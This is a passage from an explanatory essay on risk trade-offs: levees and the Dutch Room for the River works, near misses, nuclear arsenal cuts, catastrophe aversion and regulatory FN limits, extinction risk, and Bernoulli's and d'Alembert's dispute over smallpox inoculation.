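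Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because governments may build levees where they expect towns to expand. The comparison with the county only partly corrects for this. Ding and colleagues also found that the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s onward, which they attribute to laws restricting floodplain development. If they are right, governments can prevent the levee effect with such laws.

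A levee can still be worthwhile if it leads to faster building behind it. Suppose a levee reduces the chance of a flood from 1 in 25 a year to 1 in 100. The property at risk would have to quadruple before expected damage returned to its old level. Suppose also that the built-up area would have grown each year by 2 percent of its original size without the levee, but grows 62 percent faster with it. After 50 years, the area is 31 percent larger than it would have been. Expected damage is still about two-thirds lower, though each flood that gets past the levee does nearly a third more damage.

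Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *The safe development paradox*, which simulates flooding across the European Union. They compared governments that raise dikes whenever the benefits justify the cost with governments that consider raising them only after a flood. Acting early cut expected damage to homes in 2050 from about €10 billion a year to €4.5 billion. But the damage from an extreme flood rose by 4 to 9 percent on average, and by more than 30 percent in a few regions.

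The main reason was that households did less to protect themselves. The share of residential areas with flood-proofed or raised buildings fell from 39 to 36 percent, and from 16 to 11 percent in the least protected quarter of regions. Incentives that led households to weigh the risk accurately more than reversed this. When governments built dikes early and households had these incentives, a 100-year flood did 21 percent less damage in the median region than when governments waited. These figures come from assumed rules of behaviour, including an estimate of population growth from Dutch towns applied to the entire EU, so they are less reliable than the American measurements of what people built.

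There is less evidence that the levee effect kills people. The Jamuna River in Bangladesh has had a levee along its right bank since the 1960s and none along its left. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues compared settlements on both sides in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (2020). In one pair of districts, the protected side had 1,730 people per square kilometre, compared with 1,100 on the unprotected side.

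In 2017 the river reached a record height. In the countryside, 3 people per 100,000 died on the protected side and 1 per 100,000 on the unprotected side. Of two towns behind the levee, the better-protected one lost 2 people per 100,000 and the other lost 1. The water covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land, so the difference may reflect how well people were prepared. But fewer than half a million people live in the four areas combined, so these rates represent only about nine deaths, and Ferdous and colleagues urge caution. Protected areas also suffer less damage in ordinary years.

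Development can also make the flood itself more likely again. On Japan's Shinano River, a diversion channel completed in 1924 reduced the flood risk to the city of Niigata. The city then reclaimed land from the riverbed in the 1930s and 1940s, which narrowed the river so that it could carry less water. A second diversion channel followed in 1972. *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability* (Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki, 2026) puts the cost of the works needed to compensate for the reclamation at 365 billion yen, or about $2.4 billion, although the reclamation had looked profitable when planners assessed it alone.

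Governments may become part of this cycle. Once people have moved in behind a wall, governments have more to protect and a stronger case for raising it. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) calculate that policymakers who cannot commit to a long-term plan tend to build too many levees.

Levees can also make flooding worse for people nearby, because the water they keep out has to go somewhere. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, found that American home values rose by 3 to 4 percent in areas with new levees and fell by 1 to 5 percent in nearby areas that faced more flooding as a result. In a Mississippi levee district described in UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the levees prevented $51 million of damage a year but increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them.

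### Letting rivers flood more often

The Netherlands has tried the opposite trade-off, accepting more frequent floods in some places to prevent a worse one elsewhere. After high water in 1993 and 1995, the government began a €2.3 billion programme of 30 projects to give its rivers more room. One project was at the Overdiepse Polder, an area of dairy farms beside a branch of the Meuse. Dredging Today's *Overdiepse scheme completed* (2015) reports that engineers lowered the dike on the river side by 3 metres so that the polder floods about once in 25 years.

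When it does, the river's high-water level should fall by about 27 centimetres, which helps to protect the 140,000 inhabitants of Den Bosch upstream. According to Dutch Water Sector's *Room for the river*, the project cost €111 million. Eight of the 17 farming families moved onto 6-metre-high mounds connected to a new dike on the far side of the polder, and the others left. Because the land is now known to flood, nobody is likely to build there believing it is safe.

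A flood in July 2021 tested similar works upstream. The Meuse entered the Netherlands at 3,310 cubic metres a second, the highest flow on record there and about 9 percent more than in 1993. Strijker, Asselman and colleagues (2023) report in *The 2021 flood event in the Dutch Meuse and tributaries* that the water still peaked lower than in 1993 at many places, and half a metre lower at Lith.

Widening the river and lowering its floodplain contributed to this, but so did the weather. The flood wave was unusually short, so it flattened out as it travelled. That alone made the water downstream up to a metre lower than it would have been with a wave of average length, which is enough to explain the whole difference at Lith. At Maaseik, further upstream, the water was about 0.7 metres higher than in 1993.

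The works also caused damage where they were incomplete. Along one stretch that engineers had hardly widened, the water ran faster than before the programme and scoured at least 22 holes in the riverbed, 3 to 15 metres deep, damaging the banks and pipelines. A partial scheme can therefore move the danger to another part of the river.

### Whether small disasters teach caution

Frequent small floods could also help by reminding people to prepare. But people who have come through several may conclude that floods are nothing to worry about.

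Psychological research mostly suggests that *near misses*, events that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not, make people complacent. An example is a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand (Newswise, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*). Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that information about earlier near misses can make people less inclined to protect themselves.

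It can be reasonable to feel safer after a storm does no damage. Suppose a new resident thinks the chance that any given storm floods the house is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent, which averages 30 percent. After one storm without flooding, the resident should lower that estimate to 24 percent, and after three, to 16 percent. But a resident who already knows the chance of flooding, or knows that only a late change of wind saved the house, has no reason to feel safer after another storm without flooding.

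How people interpret an event seems to matter more than how often it happens. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) describes later experiments by the same three researchers on decisions about evacuating a home, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier choices, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says in *Interpreting near misses* that the reassuring interpretation is much more common.

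Results from outside the laboratory are more encouraging. In July 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had prepared for it, and Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast that September. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that looked for a "cry wolf" effect in the second evacuation and did not find one. Research covered in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) found that airlines also learn from close calls, though less than they could. Aviation has formal systems for reporting and investigating incidents, which make it harder to treat a lucky escape as a success.

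People probably learn more from a small disaster that does real damage than from a near miss, but they may not remember it for long. In Haer and colleagues' simulation, the weight households give to a flood shrinks by a factor of 1.6 with each dry year, so less than a tenth is left after five years. On that assumption, a flood every 25 years would keep people alert for only a small part of the time. People may learn even less from planned releases, because a well-run one hurts nobody. For example, when a crew brings down an avalanche, drivers waiting behind a barrier experience only a delay.

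### Smaller arsenals and low-yield warheads

Cutting nuclear arsenals raises the same problem on the largest scale, because leaders may be less afraid to start a less destructive war. An enemy might also be more tempted to strike first against a small arsenal. If a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of a country's warheads, a country with 1,000 has 100 left to retaliate with, while one with 100 has only 10. Cheating on a treaty also becomes more valuable as the numbers fall, since 50 hidden warheads give a much bigger advantage over a rival with 100 than over one with thousands.

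Supporters of reductions reply that deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, not on how many a country owns. A hundred warheads on submarines that nobody can find could destroy any country's main cities. On this view, cutting an arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 1,000 hardly changes a leader's fear of war but leaves fewer weapons for someone to steal or launch by mistake.

The historical record can't show whether reducing nuclear arsenals has changed the risk of nuclear war. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, and there was no nuclear war during that decline or between 1945 and 1986. Forty years without a nuclear war are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 7 percent, using the same bound as for the five boreholes in magma. Even a severalfold change in an annual risk of 1 percent could therefore have gone unnoticed.

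The dispute over low-yield warheads is about the power of each weapon rather than the number of weapons. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Defense Department proposed a less powerful warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles, and the Navy had deployed it by early 2020. Outside analysts estimate its yield at roughly 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's, compared with about 90 kilotons for the standard version.

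The review argued that the new warhead would make nuclear war less likely. If Russia were losing a war, it might use one small nuclear weapon, expecting an American president with only large warheads available to back down. Russia would have less reason to try this if the president could respond with a small weapon too. A safer car can make its driver less careful, but a smaller warhead may make an enemy more careful, because the enemy's caution depends on whether it believes the threat as well as on the harm it would suffer, and a smaller threat may be easier to believe.

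Critics, including the former defence secretary William Perry, answered that people are more likely to use a weapon that seems more usable. They pointed out that the United States already had low-yield bombs and cruise missiles for aircraft. Supporters replied that air defences might stop those. Critics also warned that Russia could not tell whether an approaching Trident missile carried the small warhead or several large ones, and might respond as if it carried the large ones.

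Nearly all the harm from a nuclear war would come from a full-scale exchange, so expected harm depends less on the size of the first weapon than on whether the war escalates. It is roughly the likelihood that someone uses a nuclear weapon, times the chance that this escalates to full-scale war, times the harm of such a war. If low-yield warheads made first use 50 percent more likely, the chance of escalation would have to fall by a third, for example from 60 to 40 percent, for expected harm to stay the same. If they deter first use, as predicted in the review, they could reduce expected harm even if escalation became somewhat more likely. No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, so both sides of the debate have to rely on judgements about how leaders would behave.

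## Whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

A thousand accidents that each kill one person have the same expected harm as one accident that kills a thousand. Someone who judges the single accident worse is *catastrophe averse*.

The US President and Vice President fly on separate planes so that one crash cannot kill both, as Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. Suppose any flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. Flying separately raises the chance that at least one of them dies from 1 in 1,000 to almost 2 in 1,000, but cuts the chance that both die from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths between the two of them is 0.002 either way. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the narrower spread of outcomes when the average number of deaths is the same, and call the opposite preference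 catastrophe acceptance.

### The break-even rule with a weight

Suppose the badness of a disaster is its severity raised to a power b. The intervention is then worthwhile if

(p + d)((1 − r)S)^b < pS^b.

S cancels again, which leaves

r > 1 − (p/(p + d))^(1/b).

| Rise in likelihood | Break-even cut at b = 0.5 | At b = 1 | At b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.1% | 17% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 75% | 50% | 29% |
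| Tenfold | 99% | 90% | 68% |
| 1% to certain | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

At b = 1 the original rule applies, so two floods are together as bad as the original if each does half the damage. At b = 2 a flood twice as large is four times as bad, so two floods are together as bad as the original if each does 71 percent of the damage, a cut of 29 percent. At b = 0.5 a flood has to be four times as large to be twice as bad, so two floods are together as bad as the original if each does a quarter of the damage.

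If raising interest rates in a credit boom increases the annual risk of a crisis from 4.8 to 10 percent, crises must become 52 percent less severe for the policy to break even when harm is proportional to severity. When harm grows with the square of severity (b = 2), they must become only 31 percent less severe. Even this lower threshold doesn't justify raising rates, because there is no reliable evidence that doing so makes crises milder.

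Giving large disasters extra weight can also count against triggering a release. The merged New Mexico fire of 2022 burned about 180 times the area of the smaller escaped burn further south, but at b = 2 it counts as roughly 32,000 times as bad. A catastrophe-averse forest manager would therefore need good evidence that burning prevents wildfires of that size.

Even a small extra weight on large disasters matters a lot when very many small disasters replace one large one. If b, the exponent on each earthquake's cost, is 1, replacing a $200 billion earthquake with a million small ones breaks even when each small one costs $200,000. At b = 1.2, it breaks even at $2 million each, or $2 trillion in total. At b = 2, it breaks even at $200 million each, so people would accept $200 trillion of total damage to avoid a single $200 billion earthquake.

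### Why a large disaster might be worse

Hospitals may run out of beds if one accident badly injures 1,000 people, even if they could treat the same number injured in ten accidents months apart. A large disaster can also disable the institutions people need to recover. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a large asteroid impact would probably shut down the courts, and that the Maldives probably could not buy full insurance against losing its islands.

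These are reasons to count all the harm, but they don't by themselves justify weighting the total afterwards. If a shortage of beds raises the death toll from 100 to 300, S is already 300, and squaring it would count the shortage twice. Weighting would also double-count the convex harm that made frequent releases worthwhile over repeated cycles. A weight is more useful when planners can estimate only the immediate deaths and want to account roughly for the harm that follows.

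Even a complete death toll leaves out some losses. A flood that kills all 1,000 inhabitants of a valley may also permanently end a dialect and a way of farming, while one death in each of 1,000 villages would not. Keeney's *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) accounts for such losses by modelling the direct effect on the victims separately from the indirect effect on society.

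Survivors' grief can be a reason to prefer the larger disaster, though. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. If they split up, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three in four chance of all surviving, and otherwise none of them is left to mourn. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought they should fly together.

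In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argue against any formula based on the number of deaths alone, because an accident also affects society through what it signals about future accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to years of costly new regulation. They recommend modelling these consequences directly, which would also avoid counting them twice.

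### Counting each death the same

Suppose a disaster's badness is the number of deaths raised to the power b. At b = 2, saving one person from a disaster that would kill 100 reduces its badness from 10,000 to 9,801. That reduction is 199 times as large as the reduction from saving the only victim of another accident, although each rescue saves one life. At b = 0.5, the first rescue reduces badness by only about a twentieth as much as the second. Any b other than 1 makes the value of saving someone depend on how many other people die in the same event.

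Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life, so it treats risks with the same expected deaths as equally bad. The US Environmental Protection Agency's value was about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to this approach by comparing a one in a million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certainty that 200 die. Expected deaths are 200 in each case, but Sunstein would deal with the first danger before the others, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This is plausible mainly because the country might not survive, so it doesn't show that an accident with 20 deaths is more than twice as bad as one with 10.

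### Sharing risk fairly

Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that a preference for spreading risk evenly conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose two workers face independent risks of death of 30 and 10 percent, and a safety officer can move equipment so that each faces 20 percent. Expected deaths stay at 0.4, but the chance that both die rises from 3 to 4 percent, and the chance that neither dies rises from 63 to 64 percent. The fairer arrangement therefore has a wider spread of outcomes.

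This happens whenever the risks are independent. If they are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both people die is p₁p₂, which for a given total is largest when the two are equal. Let D₁ be the badness of one death and D₂ the badness of two together. Expected badness is

(p₁ + p₂)D₁ + p₁p₂(D₂ − 2D₁).

Evening out the risks lowers this only if D₂ is less than 2D₁, but catastrophe aversion means that D₂ is more than 2D₁. As Jones-Lee notes, minimising expected deaths requires counting each death equally, which makes D₂ exactly 2D₁. No single function of the death toll can therefore satisfy all three aims.

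Keeney's result assumes independent risks, which is unrealistic for people who live under the same slope or behind the same levee. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, by Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, examines when linked risks still produce a conflict between equalizing risk and avoiding catastrophes. The conflict can disappear, for example when a coin toss decides which of two people dies. Each person has a 50 percent risk, but exactly one dies, so the risk is equal and there is no chance of losing both.

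Someone who cares about equal outcomes may still object, because one person lives and the other dies. The two are certain to end up equal only if they live or die together, which is the most catastrophic arrangement. A planner who cares about fairness could assess it separately instead of building it into the weight given to deaths.

### What people choose

Most people in surveys are not catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion, and three are mixed.

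Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the small accidents, although the other option would have lowered expected deaths by 10 percent. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate ones. Twenty percent said a single accident, and 67 percent said separate accidents.

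Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether one unidentified person out of 100 should die for certain, or whether all 100 should each face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, which rules out more than one death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

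Fairness may explain many of these choices. Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders exposed to a disease, with too little serum to protect them all fully. Giving everyone a low dose left each with a 10 percent risk of dying. Giving half of them a higher dose left that half with a 5 percent risk and the others with a 15 percent risk, so the expected number of deaths was the same. All but one of the 53 people chose equal doses, and they almost always chose the option they considered fairer. We can't tell from this how they feel about large death tolls when fairness is not at stake.

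Wording can reverse the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent preferred the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600 deaths, 78 percent preferred the gamble. In a later study that mentioned both lives saved and deaths, 43 percent chose the certain option.

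Catastrophe aversion also depends on the type of danger. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found it when they asked about nuclear accidents. Rheinberger (2010) asked about road accidents and estimated a b of 0.84. At that value, severity must fall by 56 percent to offset a doubled likelihood. Some of his respondents said that planners are responsible for repeated small accidents but that rare large ones happen by chance.

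These surveys are weak evidence on whether large disasters should get extra weight. The choices are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. People may also become numb to large numbers, so that the second hundred deaths affects them less than the first. If that explains catastrophe acceptance, the preference comes from a limit of imagination that few people would defend on reflection.

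### How regulators limit large accidents

Some regulators weight large accidents more heavily anyway. They plot how often accidents at a site would kill n or more people, and compare the curve with a limit. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form as

F(n) ≤ C/n^α,

where F(n) is the frequency per year and C is the limit for one or more deaths. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a tenth as frequent. If α is 2, it must be a hundredth as frequent. For industrial sites, the Netherlands uses α = 2 and C = 1 in 1,000, which allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) describes the same figures as the consensus towards which European practice had converged.

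Along the Dutch line, an accident that is twice as frequent must kill 29 percent fewer people, as in the rule with b = 2. Suppose a plant is expected to have an accident that kills 100 people once in a million years, which is ten times the allowed frequency. A new process makes accidents 100 times as frequent but limits them to three deaths each. The plant now meets the limit, although its expected deaths have tripled.

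Dutch flood experts proposed a different weighting, which adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths per year. A 1 percent annual chance of one death and a 0.01 percent annual chance of 100 deaths both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths per year. With the standard deviations added, they score about 0.31 and 3.0, so the second counts as roughly ten times as bad.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limit lines give inconsistent verdicts. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people may not exceed 1/n. One system has an accident every ten years that kills ten people, and another has one every century that kills 100. Each is exactly at its limit. Together they reach at most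 55 percent of the combined limit of 2/n, although neither system has changed.

This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the limit. Evans and Verlander prefer to weight every possible accident by its severity, multiply by its probability and minimise the total. The weighted break-even rule does this for a single possible disaster, and it counts improvements at any size of accident.

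In practice the limits are often flexible. Dutch authorities may approve a site that exceeds the limit if they justify the decision. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, a new Environment Act replaces the assessment of group risk with zones for fire, explosion and toxic gas. But under a provincial policy in the Provinciaal blad (2023), officials still compare the calculated group risk with the old guide value. Britain's Health and Safety Executive states in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

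Flanders goes further than a steep line by setting a maximum number of casualties, however unlikely the accident is. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use...*, defends the maximum using the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's rules for managing risk. Under these rules, planners should first dismiss unrealistic possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. Critics point out that a company can get no credit for making a worst-case accident less likely. The result also depends heavily on which accidents count as realistic under Rescher's rules, which Schaerlaekens accepts is hard to decide.

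### Disasters that nobody recovers from

A maximum makes more sense if harm increases abruptly at some size. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expects most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would prevent everything people might have done in that time.

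Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and count those deaths as 1 unit of harm. Reducing the toll from 100 to 99 percent then cuts the harm from 10 to 0.99, so the intervention would be worthwhile even if it made the disaster ten times as likely. If we count only the deaths, the same reduction offsets only about a 1 percent rise in likelihood. But if a war had twice the force needed to kill everyone, cutting that force by slightly less than half would not reduce the harm, and any increase in the war's likelihood would make matters worse.

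The result depends on what happens to the survivors. If they have a 10 percent chance of dying out anyway, the likelihood can rise only 5.3-fold. The result also depends on whether the absence of future people counts as a loss, which some philosophers deny. Richard Posner, for example, estimated the cost of extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each, and included nothing for later generations.

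If extinction is weighted as more than 99 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the rule favours killing 99 percent of humanity for certain over accepting a 1 percent chance of extinction. Many people who agree with Parfit's comparison would presumably reject that choice.

Most people don't seem to share Parfit's view at first. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought extinction should be prevented, but mostly did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors who could recover. More of them saw it as uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

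Uncertainty about the threshold also makes the jump less important. Suppose an eruption would darken the sky for ten years, and the longest darkness humanity could survive is equally likely to be anywhere from two to ten years. Shortening the darkness by one year lowers the chance that an eruption causes extinction from 100 to 87.5 percent. If extinction is all that matters, this offsets a 14 percent rise in the likelihood of an eruption, compared with 11 percent under the ordinary rule. Halving the length of the darkness offsets a 2.7-fold rise instead of a doubling. A small cut can therefore justify a large rise in likelihood only if planners have good reason to think it will bring the disaster below the threshold.

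In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does spread. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each layer fails. If those chances are 10, 20 and 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, and halving any one of the three halves it.

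An intervention that strengthens one layer of defense may weaken another. Suppose an intervention doubles the chance that a catastrophe starts, from 10 to 20 percent, but lowers the chance that resilience fails from 5 to 2 percent. The chance of extinction falls from 0.1 to 0.08 percent, while the chance of a worldwide catastrophe doubles from 2 to 4 percent. The intervention is worthwhile only if extinction is more than about 100 times as bad as a worldwide catastrophe that people survive.

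### Several catastrophes at once

These calculations treat one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can lead to bad decisions when the disasters or the costs of preventing them are large compared with the economy. City A.M.'s *Avoiding armageddon* quotes an example with three catastrophes, each worth preventing on its own. The best policy is to prevent only the second and third, even though preventing the first looks the most worthwhile.

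A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A country has an income of 100 now and will have 100 later, minus any damage from three catastrophes. One will destroy 40 of the later income unless the country spends 35 now to prevent it. The other two will destroy 20 each unless the country spends 10 now on each. Suppose that losing half its income hurts the country equally whether it starts rich or poor. It should then choose the policy with the highest product of present and later income.

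| Catastrophes prevented | Income now | Income later | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| The second only | 90 | 40 | 3,600 |
| The first only | 65 | 60 | 3,900 |
| All three | 45 | 100 | 4,500 |
| The second and third | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |

A government might face three catastrophes, one larger than the other two. If it starts with the most worthwhile project, it prevents the largest first and then benefits from preventing the other two as well. But preventing all three is worse than preventing only the two smaller ones. Once the country has paid to prevent those two, it has less to spend now and expects a better future, so it gains less from another expensive project.

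Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven threats, including a major epidemic, climate change and nuclear terrorism. City A.M. reports that a government with low risk aversion should prevent all of them except earthquakes and climate change. A more risk-averse government should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

Preventing one extinction threat can make it more valuable to prevent another. If two independent threats each have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one threat raises that chance to 50 percent, and removing the other raises it to 100 percent. A government that valued each removal separately would count a gain of 25 percentage points for each, or 50 in total, but removing both gains 75.

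## Imposing a risk now to avoid a larger one later

Before vaccines, doctors protected people from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with it. They put material from a patient's sores into a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a mild case and lifelong immunity but killed some people. In *Mathematics and Smallpox*, Körner quotes Voltaire's report that continental Europeans thought the English mad for making sure their children caught the disease "to prevent an uncertain evil".

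The practice, known as inoculation, reached England from Turkey in 1721. Tröhler (2020), in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*, describes early attempts to measure its risk. Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, counted no deaths among 61 inoculated people, while natural smallpox killed 636 of 3,405. By the bound used for the five boreholes in magma, 61 inoculations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as nearly 5 percent. James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, then gathered more than 60 reports from physicians and surgeons. He put the chance of death at about 1 in 50 from inoculation and 1 in 7 or 8 from natural smallpox.

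### Bernoulli's calculation

In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who had trained as a physician, worked out how much longer people would live on average if everyone had inoculation at birth. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints most of his paper in English, with a commentary by Sally Blower. He made four assumptions:

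- Each year smallpox infects 1 in 8 of the people who have not yet had it, whatever their age.
- It kills 1 in 8 of those it infects, again at any age.
- Nobody catches it twice.
- Other diseases are equally deadly to people who have had smallpox and people who haven't.

Bernoulli started from the astronomer Edmond Halley's table of survivors at each age in Breslau, and adjusted it to begin with 1,300 newborns. The table gave only total deaths, so he had to work out how many were due to smallpox.

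Let u be the fraction of survivors at age x who have not yet had smallpox. Infection removes an eighth of them each year. Smallpox also kills u/64 of all survivors each year, and this shrinking of the total raises u slightly. Deaths from other diseases leave u unchanged, because they strike both groups equally. Therefore

du/dx = −u/8 + u²/64,

and since u is 1 at birth,

u = 8/(7e^(x/8) + 1).

By this formula, 896 of the 1,000 children alive at age one have not had smallpox. An average of 1,098 children are at risk during the first year. An eighth of them (137) catch smallpox, and an eighth of those (17) die. Without smallpox, 1,017 children would therefore reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. Bernoulli repeated this calculation for each later year, assuming that the extra survivors would die of other causes at the usual rate.

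| Age | Survivors | Of whom not yet had smallpox | Survivors if smallpox did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,017 |
| 5 | 732 | 416 | 780 |
| 10 | 661 | 208 | 728 |
| 20 | 598 | 56 | 678 |
| 24 | 572 | 32 | 652 |

Smallpox kills about 98 of the 1,300 by age 24, or roughly 1 in 13. Gosztonyi (2021) notes in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* that several European cities had observed the same proportion, which gave some support to the assumed infection rate.

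Dividing the total years lived by 1,300 gives an average life of 26 years 7 months with smallpox and 29 years 9 months without it. If inoculation killed 1 in 200, which Bernoulli considered the worst case, the average would be 29 years 7 months, a gain of three years. At Jurin's earlier figure of 1 in 50, the average would be about 29 years 2 months, still a gain of more than two and a half years.

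### How much safer inoculation had to be

Inoculation makes infection certain, so by the rule for triggering a disaster for certain, it must cut the death rate among the infected by at least one minus the chance of catching smallpox anyway. If smallpox kills 100 of 1,300 people and 1 in 8 of those it infects, it infects about 800, or 62 percent. Inoculation must therefore be at least 38 percent less deadly than natural smallpox, killing no more than 1 in 13 of those inoculated. A death rate of 1 in 200 is a 96 percent cut, and Jurin's 1 in 50 is an 84 percent cut.

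Bernoulli's own limit was less strict. He calculated that inoculation would lengthen the average life as long as it killed fewer than 1 in 9.4 of those inoculated. The limits differ because he counted years of life instead of deaths. People who died of smallpox lost about 41 years of life on average, since most had already survived the dangerous first months. A newborn killed by inoculation lost only about 30, because many newborns would soon have died of something else.

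He also argued that the state would gain even at a risk of 1 in 9.4. More infants would die, but more people would reach 25 (576 instead of 565), so the loss would fall on "children useless to the State". The total number of years lived would be the same, and he valued years of adult work more than years of childhood, though parents might well have disagreed.

### D'Alembert's objections

Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, a French mathematician, criticised the paper before the Academy of Sciences in Paris in November 1760. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he supported inoculation but refused to measure its benefit simply by the increase in average lifespan.

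D'Alembert's clearest argument is a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live 100 years. The average player gets 50 years, far more than a newborn could expect at the time, but in *On the Duration of Life* he doubts that anyone would want to enter. He made a similar objection to the theory of gambling in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*. An even chance of winning 1,000 écus and a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning a million both average 500 écus, but he says nobody should hesitate to prefer the first.

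He argued that inoculation carries a 1 in 300 risk of dying within a month, in return for a few extra years of life. He thought the risk should count for more because it is immediate, and the extra years for less because they come at the end of life, when people are infirm. He admitted that any rule for setting these weights would be a guess.

For a newborn, a 1 in 300 risk of dying from inoculation reduces life expectancy by about one month, while escaping smallpox adds more than three years. Inoculation would be a bad choice only if those added years counted for less than a thirty-fifth as much as ordinary ones. The lottery is persuasive partly because its risk of immediate death is 150 times that of inoculation.

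Gosztonyi observes that d'Alembert seems to overlook that the gain is an average. Most people gain nothing from inoculation, because they would have escaped smallpox or survived it, but about 1 in 13 gains some 41 years, usually beginning in childhood rather than at the end of life. On Bernoulli's assumptions, a child who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it within a year. Waiting four months is therefore about as dangerous as an inoculation with a 1 in 200 risk of death, so even parents who care little about the distant future have reason to choose inoculation.

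D'Alembert had a stronger objection to the assumption that the risks are the same at every age. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, estimate from eighteenth-century records that the risk of infection peaked at about age seven and that the disease was least deadly at around 15. A healthy adult of 30 in a town without an epidemic might therefore have had much less to gain from inoculation than Bernoulli's model implies. D'Alembert also proposed a method that needs no assumption about infection. It divides the number of smallpox deaths at each age by the number of people alive at that age, then removes that death rate from the life table. Dietz and Heesterbeek consider it more widely applicable than Bernoulli's method, since it works for cancer as well as for diseases that leave people immune, but in 1760 nobody had the figures it required.

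In a 1768 letter to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, Bernoulli complained of d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had resolved to read nothing more by him.

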